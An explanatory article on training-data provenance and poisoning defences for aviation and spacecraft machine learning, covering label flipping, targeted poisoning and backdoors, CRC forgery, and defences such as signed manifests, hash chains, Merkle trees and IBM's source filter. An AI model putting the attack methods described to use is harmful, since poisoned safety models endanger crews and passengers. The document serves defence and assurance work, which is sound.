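# Dataset provenance and poisoning prevention for machine learning in aviation and spacecraft

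## Training data in aircraft and spacecraft, and the ways it goes wrong

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples. Its developers choose a general form, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the output fits the examples. For aircraft and spacecraft, the examples are flight recordings, maintenance records, camera images, simulator output and telemetry (the measurements of its own state that a spacecraft sends to the ground). An error in this data can pass into the model, and reading the model's code will not reveal it. Provenance is where a data item came from and who vouches for it. In data poisoning, somebody deliberately adds, changes or removes training data so that the trained model misbehaves.

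How much flawed training data matters depends on what the model is for. Airlines already use trained models to forecast component failures, but an engineer decides whether to inspect the part. Models that search flight-recorder data for unusual landings are still largely experimental. *Improving Variational Autoencoder using Random Fourier Transformation* (2026), a typical study, uses 160-second recordings of final approaches, some with known anomalies in flap setting, flight path or speed. Landing by camera is also experimental. In 2020, Airbus finished a test programme in which an airliner took off and landed with the help of image recognition. About 450 of the programme's roughly 500 flights served only to collect video.

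Spacecraft ground controllers use learned detectors alongside fixed alarm limits to check telemetry. The European Space Agency's small satellite Φ-sat-1, launched in 2020, carried an experimental neural network that discarded cloudy pictures before transmission. A repair mission would need to estimate another spacecraft's position and orientation from pictures, which is mostly experimental.

Aviation requires more rigorous development where a failure could do more harm. Engineers assign each function a development assurance level based on the worst effect of its failure, from A, where failure could destroy the aircraft, to E, where it has no effect on safety. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, level A software must meet 71 objectives, level D 26 and level E none. Many of those objectives require tracing code back to requirements, which gives little assurance about a model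 whose behaviour depends on its trained parameters. The European aviation regulator therefore asks for learning assurance, its name for the planned activities that give confidence in a trained model and its data.

### One flight, from sensor to model

Suppose an Airbus A320 flies an ordinary route, and its recording later helps train a model to detect failing valves in the bleed air system, which takes compressed air from the engines and regulates its pressure and temperature. The flight is hypothetical, but the steps mostly follow *Pneuma*, a public benchmark of 71,451 airline flights by four aircraft types. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) still call the benchmark preliminary.

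Sensors measure pressure, temperature and valve position throughout the flight. A fault in the thin line that feeds a pressure sensor can make the sensor's readings disagree with those of neighbouring sensors. Someone with access to the wiring could also deliberately feed in a smooth signal that looks healthy.

A quick access recorder, which is separate from the crash-protected recorder, stores the measurements for routine use. *GM1 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring*, guidance from the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), describes two ways to retrieve the data. Staff can remove a cheap storage medium, or the aircraft can send the file over a secure wireless link near the gate. At this point a clerk can file the recording under the wrong aircraft, or an intruder on the ground server can swap it for another.

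Flight recorder data is a stream of whole numbers that has to be decoded. The CAA's *Approval, Operational Serviceability and Readout of Aircraft Flight Recorders* (2023) explains a format in which each number, or count, runs from 0 to 4,095, and a separate document, the data frame layout, gives its meaning and scale. In one worked example, an altitude of 10,000 feet becomes 625 counts, at 16 feet per count. In another, the scale allows negative altitudes, so zero feet is near the middle of the range and 10,000 feet becomes 2,672 counts. Decoding the second recording with the first layout would put the aircraft at 42,752 feet. An engineer would notice that, since an A320 cannot fly so high, but a scale that is wrong by two per cent is much harder to notice. An attacker could introduce such an error deliberately by editing the conversion table, which would shift every decoded value and leave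 the raw file intact. British accident investigators recognised the accidental problem long ago and recommended, in a passage the CAA reprints, that every readout report cite the layout by document number and issue status.

Filtering can remove data that matters for safety. Lin and colleagues dropped flights with missing variables or corrupted sensor streams, kept between 9 and 21 of the thousands of variables that an airliner logs, and cut each flight down to windows around four transitions, such as the one from climb to cruise. *A Neural ODE Approach to Aircraft Flight Dynamics Modelling* (2025) kept one data point every four seconds, which suits slowly changing quantities such as altitude. Recorders typically sample vertical acceleration eight times a second, so keeping one value every four seconds would discard 31 of every 32 and could erase a hard landing. *PilotBench* (2026), a benchmark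 of light-aircraft flights, lost only 1.7% of its data to quality filters, but one filter removed moments with large errors in the inertial measurements, and some of those may be the violent manoeuvres that matter most for training a safety model. An attacker who can change the filter settings could remove chosen flights by making a threshold slightly stricter, without forging any data.

The label is the answer attached to a training example, in this case "normal" or "warning". Lin and colleagues took each confirmed fault from the maintenance logs and labelled the 100 flights before it as warnings. Flights counted as normal only if they were not among the 500 before or the 50 after any fault, which keeps early wear out of the normal class. The rule is sensible, but it labels a flight by how close it was to a logged fault, not by what its recording shows. Some of the 100 flights may show no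 symptom, and if a mechanic repaired a fault without logging it, the warning flights before it are labelled normal. Someone who deliberately entered a false fault date would shift all 100 warning labels without changing any recorder file.

Human review helps, but reviewers can share the same mistake. *PilotBench* filled in the 45% of its flight-phase labels that were missing by applying rules and then having experts check the results. It reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.93 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). That doesn't prove the labels are correct, because reviewers who share a wrong rule will also agree.

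Real faults are scarce, so developers often add artificial examples. *LiteInception* (2026) describes a fault classifier for Cessna 172s whose rarest fault class made up less than 1% of the examples. Real recordings were slightly stretched and compressed in time to produce more examples until all the classes were equally large. This balances the class sizes, but many altered copies of one failure still show only that failure. A simulator can generate new failures, but it can also get their physics wrong. Models trained on simulated data can therefore perform worse on real data, a loss known as the simulator-to-reality gap. An attacker who changed a single simulator setting would introduce the same false pattern into every simulated flight.

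The developers then split the examples into a training set and a test set held out from training; *LiteInception* used a ratio of eight to two. If the 100 flights before one valve failure are spread across both sets, the model is tested on a valve it was trained on, and the test score overstates its performance. Someone who controls the split can also exclude from the test set the flights that would expose a poisoned model.

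During training, a script may load last month's version of the dataset, or an insider may alter the training code. These risks recur because models are retrained as aircraft age and fleets change. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, assumes that operational data feeds continuous or periodic retraining. Faults that the first model missed can then enter the new training data labelled "normal". An attacker who never had access to the original dataset can also poison the retrained model by influencing ordinary operational data.

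### What a poisoner wants

Most known cases of poisoning happened at the retraining step. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the March 2025 edition of a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the current reference for the vocabulary. It describes poisoning as difficult to carry out in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training. The cases it documents involve Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Gmail's spam filter and the malware service VirusTotal, all of which kept learning from material that outsiders sent in. None involves an aircraft or a spacecraft. A research attack on detectors that guard industrial plants is more relevant to them. Operators retrain such detectors on recent sensor data because plants drift, as engines and satellites do. During retraining, the attacker imitates the signals of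 corrupted sensors so that a later attack looks normal.

Vassilev and colleagues classify data poisoning by its effect. Availability poisoning lowers the model's performance in general. The crudest method is label flipping, which in the A320 example would mean marking warning flights as normal across the whole dataset. It may require poisoning a large share of the examples, and it usually shows up in ordinary performance figures, though it is easier to notice if those figures were good before. Lin and colleagues set each model's alarm threshold so that it caught at least 10% of the warning flights, then measured what share of the alarms were correct. For the classifier with the best overall score, that share was 100% on an A320 sensing-line fault and 29% on a Boeing 787 compressor fault. Poisoning would stand out in the first case, but in the second engineers would probably attribute the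 poor performance to the difficulty of the problem.

Targeted poisoning changes the model's output on a few chosen inputs, such as the flights of one aircraft. Overall accuracy barely changes, so the attack doesn't show up in the performance figures. A variant targets a whole subgroup, such as every A321 in the fleet. Vassilev and colleagues cite an impossibility result on defending against this variant. They recommend only restricting access to the data, cleaning and validating it, and attesting its provenance and integrity.

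A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. In the first published example, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed those images' labels. The trained classifier then assigned any picture with the patch to the attacker's chosen class. The attacker has to tamper with the training data and later place the trigger in an input while the model is in service. The model behaves normally until the trigger appears, so testing it on data without the trigger does not reveal the backdoor.

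Defenders look for backdoors by clustering the training examples, reconstructing a likely trigger or inspecting the finished model. Most of these methods were developed for image classifiers with a fixed trigger, so it is uncertain how well they work on recorder data and telemetry. Vassilev and colleagues also report a finding that, without further assumptions about the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature of the data. In aviation data, a genuine but very rare failure can appear, like a backdoor, as a small cluster of odd examples with an unusual label, so a detector that deletes outliers may delete the examples of that failure.

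*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks differently, by whether the attacker alters the labels, the inputs, or both. Attacks that change only the inputs, known as clean-label attacks, matter most where labels come from a separate process such as a maintenance log. An expert who reviews those labels will find them all correct.

Kiribuchi and colleagues criticize NIST's scheme for having overlapping categories. For example, model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the trained model directly, has three identifiers depending on aim and setting. They combine five of NIST's entries into one class, data poisoning. Anyone who copies the identifiers should also check NIST's web page for the report by Vassilev and colleagues, which has a June 2025 note about an error on a page of the attack index.

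### Four questions to ask of a dataset

Accidents and attacks enter at the same steps, and the same controls often catch both. Each control, though, answers only one kind of question.

| Question | Control | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Is the file unchanged? | Hash | A sensor fault that was in the file from the start |
| Did it come from the claimed source? | Digital signature, source allowlist | A wrong entry by an authorised mechanic |
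| Is its content true? | Independent evidence, with some help from poisoning detectors | A false pattern that agrees with all the available evidence |
| Does the whole set cover the conditions of use? | Comparison with the operational design domain, tests on real data | A condition that nobody thought to list |

A hash is a short fixed-length value computed from a file, which in practice changes if any bit of the file changes. Take a file that holds one character, 0, for landing gear up. The common hash function SHA-256 turns it into a string of 64 characters that begins 5feceb66. Change the 0 to a 1, for gear down, and the string begins 6b86b273. The comparison works only if the original hash is somewhere the attacker cannot reach, because anyone who edits the file can also compute a new hash for it. (Navigation databases have long used a relative of the hash, the checksum.)

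A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular secret key approved a file and that the file has not changed since. A source allowlist lists the only sources a training pipeline will accept data from. When a pipeline uses both, an intruder who swaps an A320's file on the ground server will fail unless he also has the key.

Neither control verifies that the data is correct. If the mechanic signs a log with the wrong date, the signature is valid but 100 labels are wrong. Detecting the error requires evidence from another source, such as a second sensor, a check against the laws of physics, or an inspection of the worn valve. Statistical poisoning detectors also partly help, though they work better when the attacker controls a large fraction of the data than when the attack is small and stealthy.

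Decoding, filtering and windowing all produce new files, so the hash of the original recording cannot be used to verify the training set. A lineage record documents each step from a source recording to a training set and a trained model. For the A320 flight, it would list the raw file, the version of the layout document, the filter thresholds, the log entry behind the label and the set the flight ended up in. The record's keepers can also sign it. An investigator could use it to find the edited conversion table. Vassilev and colleagues place provenance and integrity attestation after dataset cleaning. If a team signs the dataset before cleaning it, the signature also covers any poisoned data in it.

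The last question is whether the dataset as a whole covers the conditions the system will face, which checks on single files cannot settle. The operational design domain is the range of conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as weather, lighting, altitude and airport type. Rare-event coverage is how well a dataset represents events that are rare but important for safety. *PilotBench* contains 38 hours of flight on two light-aircraft types, from visual-flight circuits and instruction sorties. Even if every record is accurate, a model trained on it has probably learned little about icing or a night approach in cloud. The recordings in *A Neural ODE Approach to Aircraft Flight Dynamics Modelling* came from nine A320s of one airline over two years. Airlines own such data and rarely share it, so a developer with an impeccable record for every flight may still have no way to find out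 how the model would perform on another airline's aircraft.

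## Navigation databases: how aviation already protects safety data

A flight management system is the computer that calculates an airliner's route and guides the autopilot along it. It takes the positions of runways and waypoints, and the procedures for flying between them, from a navigation database that airlines replace every 28 days. A wrong entry can steer an aircraft to the wrong place, and the industry has a detailed routine for keeping wrong entries out. The database is not training data, but parts of this routine would also suit training data.

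RTCA, a US standards body, published the main standard for this work, DO-200B, in June 2015. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the equivalent ED-76A. Both bodies have since issued new editions, the European one being *Standards for Processing Aeronautical Data* (2024), or ED-76B. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2026) does not expect to finish its matching guidance until September 2027, so its current guidance is still based on DO-200B. In that guidance, *Acceptance of Aeronautical Data Processes and Associated Databases* (2016), the FAA acknowledges that it had no means of overseeing navigation databases before 2005, although aircraft had relied on them since the 1970s.

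The routine starts with data quality requirements, which state in writing how good the data must be for its use. They cover accuracy, resolution, timeliness, completeness, format, traceability to the origin, and assurance level, which is the confidence that nothing has corrupted the data. Each organisation in the chain agrees on these requirements with its supplier. The supplier Jeppesen, for example, puts them in a document that its customers accept, according to its *Certifications and Letters of Acceptance*.

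### One runway threshold, from survey to aircraft

A runway's threshold is the start of the part available for landing. In March 2015, an Airbus A330 landed partly on the grass at Kathmandu with the wrong threshold coordinate for runway 02 in its database, so investigators reconstructed that coordinate's history in detail. The account below follows *Investigation of Runway Excursion Accident of Turkish Airlines TC-JOC, A330-303, at TIA* (2015), by Nepal's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission.

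The state where an airport lies has its coordinates surveyed and publishes them. Nepal had published this threshold as 27°41′02.007″ N, 85°21′12.215″ E, where one unit in the last digit is about three centimetres. Surveying and publication fall under the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) rather than DO-200B. In Europe, EUROCONTROL (2014) lists the minimum accuracy, resolution and integrity for each kind of data item.

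In January 2015 Nepal's aviation authority announced that it would move the runway threshold 120 metres north for construction work. Its staff worked out the new position with a coordinate calculator downloaded from the internet, and the authority published it in whole seconds, as 27°41′06″ N, 85°21′13″ E. That point was about 26 metres left of the centreline, which put it off the 46-metre-wide runway.

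Rounding alone doesn't explain the error, although the commission drew attention to the low resolution. At Kathmandu's latitude, one second is about 31 metres from north to south and 27 metres from east to west, so correct rounding can shift a point by at most about 21 metres. The commission compared the points on Google Earth and found a shift of 26 metres. If that figure is right, there was another mistake, perhaps cutting off digits instead of rounding them. Calculating the bearing and distance from the published coordinates was enough to show that the new threshold was out of line with the runway.

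On 4 February, the day before the move was due to take effect, the authority cancelled it by a notice to pilots, and the runway never changed. But the cut-off date for the next 28-day database had already passed, and the suppliers had entered the new threshold. The following database still contained the error, although the authority had issued another cancellation on 1 March. The coordinate could be traced to a genuine official publication, but the information was out of date and inaccurate.

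The next organisation in the chain is the data supplier, which collects publications from many states and converts them to a common format. The FAA can recognise a supplier's processes with a Type 1 letter of acceptance, such as the one it sent to Boeing Digital Aviation Solutions (FAA, 2023). The supplier has to verify all its data, which means checking that processing has not altered the values. The FAA expects more checks on data where an error would be more dangerous.

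Validation is a separate check of whether a value is right for the real runway. The FAA exempts suppliers from validating data that comes from an official state publication or another source it recognises as authoritative, though it recommends further checks where possible. This guidance is American and later than the accident, but a supplier could comply with it while faithfully copying the Kathmandu coordinate. The exemption is reasonable because a supplier cannot resurvey the world's runways, but it means that a state's own mistakes are caught only if someone happens to notice them.

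An avionics manufacturer then packs the data into the format of a particular flight management system. This step requires a Type 2 letter, which lists the equipment compatible with the database. The manufacturer may let another company do the packing but remains responsible for the process, and must show that the software tools involved are reliable enough.

Finally, the airline loads the database. Each delivery comes with a release statement, which gives the status of the supplier's letter and lists known departures from the agreed requirements. The airline must read this statement before loading the data and is ultimately responsible for making sure the data suits its use. A supplier that confirms a safety-related error must tell its customers, the FAA and the source within 72 hours.

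Error reports also have to travel back up the chain. On 2 March, a Turkish Airlines crew reported that their instruments had shown a perfect approach to Kathmandu while the aircraft was too high and to the left, but the airline did not process the report in time. A 72-hour limit on the supplier would not have helped, because the 72 hours start only when the supplier learns of the error.

Two days later another crew flew the approach in fog and left the autopilot on until 14 feet above the ground. The right main wheels touched down 21.6 metres left of the centreline and the left ones 32.1 metres, so the middle of the aircraft was about 27 metres left of the centreline, almost exactly the error in the database. All 235 people on board got out, one with a slight injury.

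The commission named the crew's decision to continue without seeing the runway as the probable cause, and did not list the coordinate among the contributing factors. It reasoned that pilots who could see the runway would have steered back to the centreline, as they presumably had on earlier flights with the same database. ICAO's *Lessons Learned Runway Excursion Accident of Turkish Airlines TC-JOC*, a set of slides from a later regional meeting, lists the coordinate as a major contributing factor. The touchdown position supports that assessment, since the database determined where the aircraft went before the crew's decision removed the last chance to correct its path.

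US and European regulators approve a data supplier's processes instead of checking each value. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2019) states that the data itself is not subject to certification. A certificate is therefore evidence that a supplier handles data carefully, but the data can still be wrong.

### What a checksum catches

The industry commonly uses a cyclic redundancy check (CRC) to detect accidental damage between these steps. The sender treats the file as one long binary number, divides it by a fixed number and attaches the remainder. The receiver repeats the division and compares the two remainders. The arithmetic has no carrying, so subtracting one binary number from another flips every bit where the second has a 1.

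For the four-bit message 1101 and the divisor 1011, the sender adds three zeros to make room for the remainder, divides 1101000 by 1011 and gets 001. If noise changes the message to 1100, the remainder becomes 010 and the receiver rejects the message.

A CRC often has 32 bits, which gives 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values. If corruption scrambles a file at random, a well-designed CRC of this size misses it about once in 4.3 billion cases. It also catches every error confined to 32 consecutive bits, so it is good at detecting short bursts of noise on a data link.

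A cyclic redundancy check does not protect against deliberate changes. In ordinary arithmetic, dividing either 17 or 24 by 7 leaves a remainder of 3, because the two numbers differ by 7. Similarly, flipping the bits of 1101 wherever the divisor has a 1 gives 0110, which leaves the same remainder, 001. An attacker can move a runway threshold in a real file and then adjust 32 bits in an unused field to restore the original remainder. The divisor is public, and a laptop can do the calculation in well under a second.

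A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 has no such known shortcut. Finding a second file that matches a given file's hash by trial and error would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, a 78-digit number. An insider who prepares both the honest file and the altered one has an easier task, because any matching pair will do, but would still need about 2¹²⁸ attempts (roughly 3 × 10³⁸), far more than any existing computer could make.

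The FAA requires suppliers to guard against both accidental and intentional corruption, with stricter controls for more critical data, but its paragraph on data security does not prescribe an algorithm. A CRC alone would protect only against accidental corruption. A hash stored out of the attacker's reach, or a signature over the whole dataset, also helps protect against intentional corruption. Neither would have caught the Kathmandu coordinate at any step, because it was already wrong when the authority published it.

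### From databases to training sets

Engineers from Safran, Thales, the French railway company SNCF and Continental examined how much of this routine would work for machine learning. In *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification*, Picard, Chapdelaine and colleagues (2020) conclude that the general approach of DO-200B also applies to machine learning but is not sufficient. They propose three documents: one with general rules for building datasets (about 50 in the first version), one specifying what a particular dataset must contain, and one describing how to check each requirement.

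The paper's example comes from the railways. A camera on a train photographs a light signal, and a trained model has to recognise which signal is showing. The paper rates the safety of railway signalling as roughly equivalent to level A in aviation.

The first difficulty is deciding what the dataset should cover. The system requirements may specify "day and night", but they won't include the tilt of the track, which changes the angle of the signal in the image. Picard and colleagues therefore follow the light from the signal to the camera sensor and list everything on the way that could alter the image, such as rain and camera vibration. They keep conditions that human drivers find difficult, and warn that a model may also be sensitive to conditions a driver would ignore, such as temperature.

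The paper works through one check in detail. The height of the sun affects shadows and glare, so the specification states what share of the images should fall into each range of sun elevation. A program calculates the elevation for every image from its time and GPS position, counts the images in each range and compares the counts with the specification. No range may be off by more than 10%. This works only if the camera system recorded time and position, which is why the paper recommends writing the checks before anyone collects data.

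The paper doesn't specify whether the 10% tolerance is relative or in percentage points, and the difference matters most for rare conditions. Suppose the specification requires 5% of the images to have the sun just above the horizon. If the tolerance is a tenth of that share, the dataset needs between 4.5% and 5.5%. If it is ten percentage points, a dataset with no such images passes. Checking one condition at a time can also miss gaps in combinations of conditions, because a dataset can have the right share of images with low sun and the right share with rain but none with both.

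Picard and colleagues show that such checks can be written, but they do not train a model to test their method, so their paper does not establish how much the checks improve safety.

### Where the analogy breaks down

The table compares a runway threshold with the hypothetical A320 valve dataset from the previous section.

| Requirement | Runway threshold | Valve dataset | Does the practice transfer? |
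|---|---|---|---|
| Format and resolution | Field layout, decimal places | Data frame layout, sampling rate | Yes |
| Assurance level | CRC or hash on each file | Hash on each file and on the list of files | Yes |
| Traceability | Official publication, supplier | Aircraft, maintenance log, processing steps | Yes, with more steps to record |
| Accuracy | Distance from the surveyed point | Match between each label and the valve's real condition | Partly: often nobody inspected the valve |
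| Timeliness | Valid for one 28-day cycle | No expiry date, but the fleet ages | Partly |
| Completeness | Every runway on a list | Every way a valve can fail | No: there is no full list |

A surveyor can measure the runway threshold at Kathmandu again without considering any other runway in the database. The quality of a training set, however, depends on its examples taken together. If all the warning flights took place in summer and all the normal ones in winter, the model may learn to recognise warm air instead of a failing valve. Inspecting the flights one by one would not reveal this, because every recording may be accurate and every label correct.

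The completeness requirement changes for the same reason. Picard and colleagues point out that anyone can check whether a database covers "all runways and taxiways of all airports in France", whereas a trained model usually has infinitely many possible inputs. Developers have to use a statistical sample instead of a complete list and justify their choice. Regulators address this task in rules written for machine learning.

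The exception for authoritative sources should not apply to machine learning data at all. A state is legally responsible for its runway coordinates, but no comparable authority decides whether a valve was healthy on a particular flight. A team that accepts maintenance entries without further checks because they come from an approved source would have the same weakness that was exposed at Kathmandu, and its source would be less reliable.

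Prompt error reporting is worth copying for machine learning, though correcting an error in training data takes more work. A supplier can replace a wrong coordinate in the next navigation database, and until then the airline can forbid the affected approach. A wrong label has already influenced the parameters of every model trained on it. The developers would have to find those models, retrain them and test them again, and without a lineage record they may not know which models used the label.

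## Signed lineage records and source allowlists

A lineage record is useful only if nobody can secretly rewrite it and somebody checks it before training. Researchers at Microsoft have published a design that uses signatures to keep altered files out of training, and researchers at IBM have published one that uses the data's origin to find sources that make a model worse.

### Microsoft's signed manifests

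In *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, Stokes, England and Kane (2021) describe VAMP, a system they adapted from an earlier design for authenticating images and video. They preferred prevention to statistical detection because detectors miss some poisoned data and reject some clean data.

The main component is the manifest, a small file that describes a dataset, a program or a trained model and includes its hash. For the valve detector in the A320 example, the procedure would be:

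1. The team that builds the dataset hashes the recordings and the labels, writes the hashes into a manifest and signs it with a secret key. A certificate from a recognised authority links the key to the team.
2. The suppliers of the training software do the same for their source code and packages.
3. Before training, the model's developers check every signature, recompute every hash from the files they actually have, and compare the results with the manifests.
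4. After training, the developers hash and sign the model. Its manifest points back to the manifests of the data it learned from.
5. An airline that receives the model checks its signature and hash before using it. It can also check the new flights it feeds in, if they have a manifest.

Small datasets need only one hash each. For large ones, the creators divide the file into chunks and hash each chunk, so that several computers can share the checking. Checking the data continuously during training is more complicated, because neural networks usually learn from small batches of examples, and developers try several batch sizes to see which works best. The hash of a batch of 64 flights can't verify a batch of 128, so the creators would need a separate set of hashes for every size.

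VAMP also writes each manifest, or its hash, to a ledger designed so that nobody can alter earlier entries. The ledger preserves the order in which manifests arrived, even if a signer's computer clock is wrong or the signer has set it back. A manifest written after an incident but backdated to before it would still appear after every entry made before the incident.

Stokes and colleagues built VAMP as a web service, but they report no attack on it and no measurement of how much it slows training. They write that the system's integrity is assured if all the hashes match, which is true only in the sense that the files are the ones the signers approved.

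A certificate also doesn't show whether the signer should be supplying data for this model. Developers need an allowlist of accepted keys for that, preferably with limits on what each key may sign. For example, a simulator company's key should not be valid for maintenance logs.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which sets technical standards for tracing photographs and video, has extended its format in a similar way. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* cites the Microsoft paper. Most dataset formats can't hold a manifest inside the file, so C2PA suggests putting it in a separate "sidecar" file. For a dataset with many files, one top-level manifest can list each file's address and hash.

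C2PA also recommends separate manifests for the training, test and evaluation sets. An attacker can poison a model without altering any examples, by moving them between these sets or changing the order in which the model sees them. If the manifests also listed the aircraft and fault associated with each flight, an auditor could see whether flights before the same valve failure were in both the training and test sets. The examples in the guidance are only illustrations. One gives the same hash for a model's structure, parameters and training data, which would not happen with three different files.

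C2PA acknowledges in its security considerations that the format does not protect against someone removing a manifest completely. A training pipeline should therefore reject files without manifests, since accepting them makes its checks easy to bypass.

### One flight's chain of hashes

A manifest for the finished valve dataset doesn't protect the steps that produced it. A hash chain links the lineage record's entries for those steps, so that nobody can change an early one without affecting all the later ones. The hash for step i is

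h(i) = H(data, metadata, h(i−1))

where H is the hash function, the data is the output of the step, and the metadata states who carried out the step, when, and with which software. The last item is the hash of the previous step, which is zero for the first one.

SHA-256 is too long to work out by hand, so the example below uses a two-digit toy hash. The toy hash is the last two digits of (3 × data) + (7 × metadata) + (9 × previous hash). Small numbers stand in for the contents of the files.

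| Step | Data | Metadata | Previous hash | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Download the recording | 41 | 12 (aircraft) | 0 | 07 |
| 2. Decode it | 58 | 5 (layout version) | 07 | 72 |
| 3. Filter and cut it | 33 | 20 (filter settings) | 72 | 87 |
| 4. Label it | 1 ("warning") | 64 (log entry) | 87 | 34 |
| 5. Put it in the training set | 90 | 3 (dataset version) | 34 | 97 |

For step 4, the sum is 3 × 1 + 7 × 64 + 9 × 87 = 1,234, so the hash is 34.

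Suppose someone changes the label from 1 to 0, meaning "normal". The sum falls to 1,231 and the hash becomes 31, which doesn't match the recorded 34. The attacker can overwrite the 34, but then step 5 gives 70 instead of 97. Overwriting the 97 as well makes the whole chain consistent again, so the final hash, like any other, needs a signature or a copy the attacker can't reach. If the record's keepers sign the hash of every step, an investigator can also see that the two versions agree up to step 3 and that someone changed the label.

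With the toy hash, unlike SHA-256, an attacker can easily change the inputs and still get the same hash. If the attacker also changes the log entry from 64 to 93, step 4 gives 1,434, and the hash is 34 again.

The program that computes the hashes must also keep the fields separate. If it just joins them, version 1 of layout 23 and version 12 of layout 3 both become 123 and get the same hash. Stokes and colleagues use standardised file formats that allow only one way to write a given record.

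Sometimes a label has to change for a good reason, such as a mechanic correcting the date of a fault. The dataset team then adds new records for steps 4 and 5 and keeps the old ones. Under the 100-flight rule, correcting one date could mean relabeling as many as 200 flights, and the record would show that the same correction caused all of those changes.

### One file among a million

A large dataset contains many such chains, and signing each one would be cumbersome. A Merkle tree combines their final hashes into one value. With four files, the dataset team hashes each file to get h1, h2, h3 and h4. It hashes h1 and h2 together to get h12, and h3 and h4 together to get h34. Then it hashes h12 and h34 together to get the root, the only value it has to sign.

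To check the third file, a developer computes h3 from the file and requests two hashes from the tree, h4 and h12, one from each level. The developer computes h34 from h3 and h4, then computes the root from h12 and h34. If the result matches the signed root, the file is the one the team included.

Each doubling of the dataset adds one level to the hash tree, so checking one file among 2²⁰ (1,048,576) takes 20 hashes. At 32 bytes each, these take up 640 bytes, compared with about 34 megabytes for a list of all the hashes. Checking one of the 71,451 flights in the *Pneuma* benchmark would take 17 hashes.

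Thirty-four megabytes is not much for a developer who already has the whole dataset, and both C2PA and Stokes and colleagues use plain lists. A Merkle tree is more useful when outsiders need to check individual files. An airline could prove to an investigator that a particular flight was in a training set without handing over data from its other flights. But the tree does not prove that the dataset is complete. If the team left out every flight with a failed valve before building the tree, all the checks would still pass.

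*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a study of sound classifiers, recommends combining a hash for each file, a Merkle tree for the dataset and signatures that should withstand quantum computers. In its attack experiments, when the targeted class was a small minority of the dataset, changing the labels alone worked as well as changing them and adding a backdoor trigger. If this also applies to flight data, the labels of rare failures need the most protection.

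### Withdrawing a source

If an airline discovers that one of its maintenance stations has been entering wrong fault dates for a year, it needs to know which models were trained on them. Each item's manifest points back to the sources it was made from, so the airline first finds every item whose manifest points to that station. It then finds every item whose manifest points to those items, and repeats this until it finds nothing new.

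| Item | Made from | Affected? |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1 | Stations A and B | No |
| Dataset 2 | Stations A, B and C | Yes |
| Model 1 | Dataset 1 | No |
| Model 2 | Dataset 2 | Yes |
| Model 3 | Model 2, trained further on another airline's flights | Yes, through Model 2 |
| Dataset 3 | New flights from station A, labelled by Model 2 | Yes, through its labels |
| Model 4 | Dataset 3 | Yes, through those labels |

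The search finds Dataset 2 first, then Model 2, then Model 3 and Dataset 3, and finally Model 4. No flight in Dataset 3 came from station C, so searching the raw files for station C's name would miss both Dataset 3 and Model 4. The airline finds them only if somebody recorded that Model 2 labeled Dataset 3. The airline should also record less obvious uses of data, such as flights that engineers used only to choose an alarm threshold.

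C2PA's guidance covers part of this. When developers train an existing model further, the new model's manifest should list both the original model and the additional data. C2PA also recommends a manifest for each checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training). If station C's data entered training only after a certain checkpoint, the developers may be able to resume from there instead of starting again.

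The search identifies the models that could have learned from the wrong dates. The airline has to retest each of them to find out whether the dates made it perform worse. It can still leave Model 1 in service, which it could not justify without the records.

### IBM's search for bad sources

In that example, the airline already knew which source was bad. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, use provenance to find bad sources. They assume that an attacker can usually take over only some of the devices or accounts that supply data. Poisoned examples should therefore come in groups with the same origin, and testing each group together should show its effect more clearly than testing examples one by one.

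The method needs a set of verified, trusted examples. The developers divide the remaining data into groups, for example by device, software version or user account. For each group, they train one model with the group and one without it, and test both on the trusted examples. If the model without the group is more accurate, they remove the group permanently before testing the next. With 12 devices and 1,000 examples, the method needs retraining for only 12 groups. Reject on Negative Impact, an earlier method that tests examples individually, would need about 1,000 rounds.

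A variant works without trusted examples. The developers split each group's data into a training half and an evaluation half, and ignore a group's own evaluation data when they judge that group, so a bad source can't influence its own assessment. In a small simulation, removing poisoned training data seemed to reduce accuracy from 82% to 78%, because the poisoned evaluation data still counted wrong answers as correct. When the researchers ignored that evaluation data too, accuracy rose to 93%.

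The main experiments tested only the version with trusted examples. One used artificial data with two features and two classes. When two of the 12 devices supplied 200 poisoned examples out of 1,000, the filter needed at least 120 trusted examples to help at all, and it came close to perfect detection with 280. Another experiment used pictures of handwritten zeros and fours. Of the 120 training examples, 20 were poisoned, and the filter approached perfect detection with 150 trusted examples, more than the entire training set.

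The researchers then varied the share of compromised devices from 10% to 70%. These are the average accuracies on the artificial data when each device supplied 50 examples:

| Compromised devices | Clean data only | No defence | IBM's filter | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93% | 86% | 83% | 89% |
| 30% | 93% | 50% | 73% | 51% |
| 50% | 92% | 50% | 83% | 50% |
| 70% | 91% | 50% | 56% | 50% |

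The filter helped a lot when the attack was large, but with 10% of devices compromised it did worse than no defence, probably because it removes a group whenever doing so improves accuracy, even slightly. With 120 trusted examples, a single changed answer moves the accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, which is enough to throw out an honest device. The results are also uneven, since the filter did better with half the devices compromised than with 30%. In a separate test with 100 examples per device, it didn't help once half the devices were compromised.

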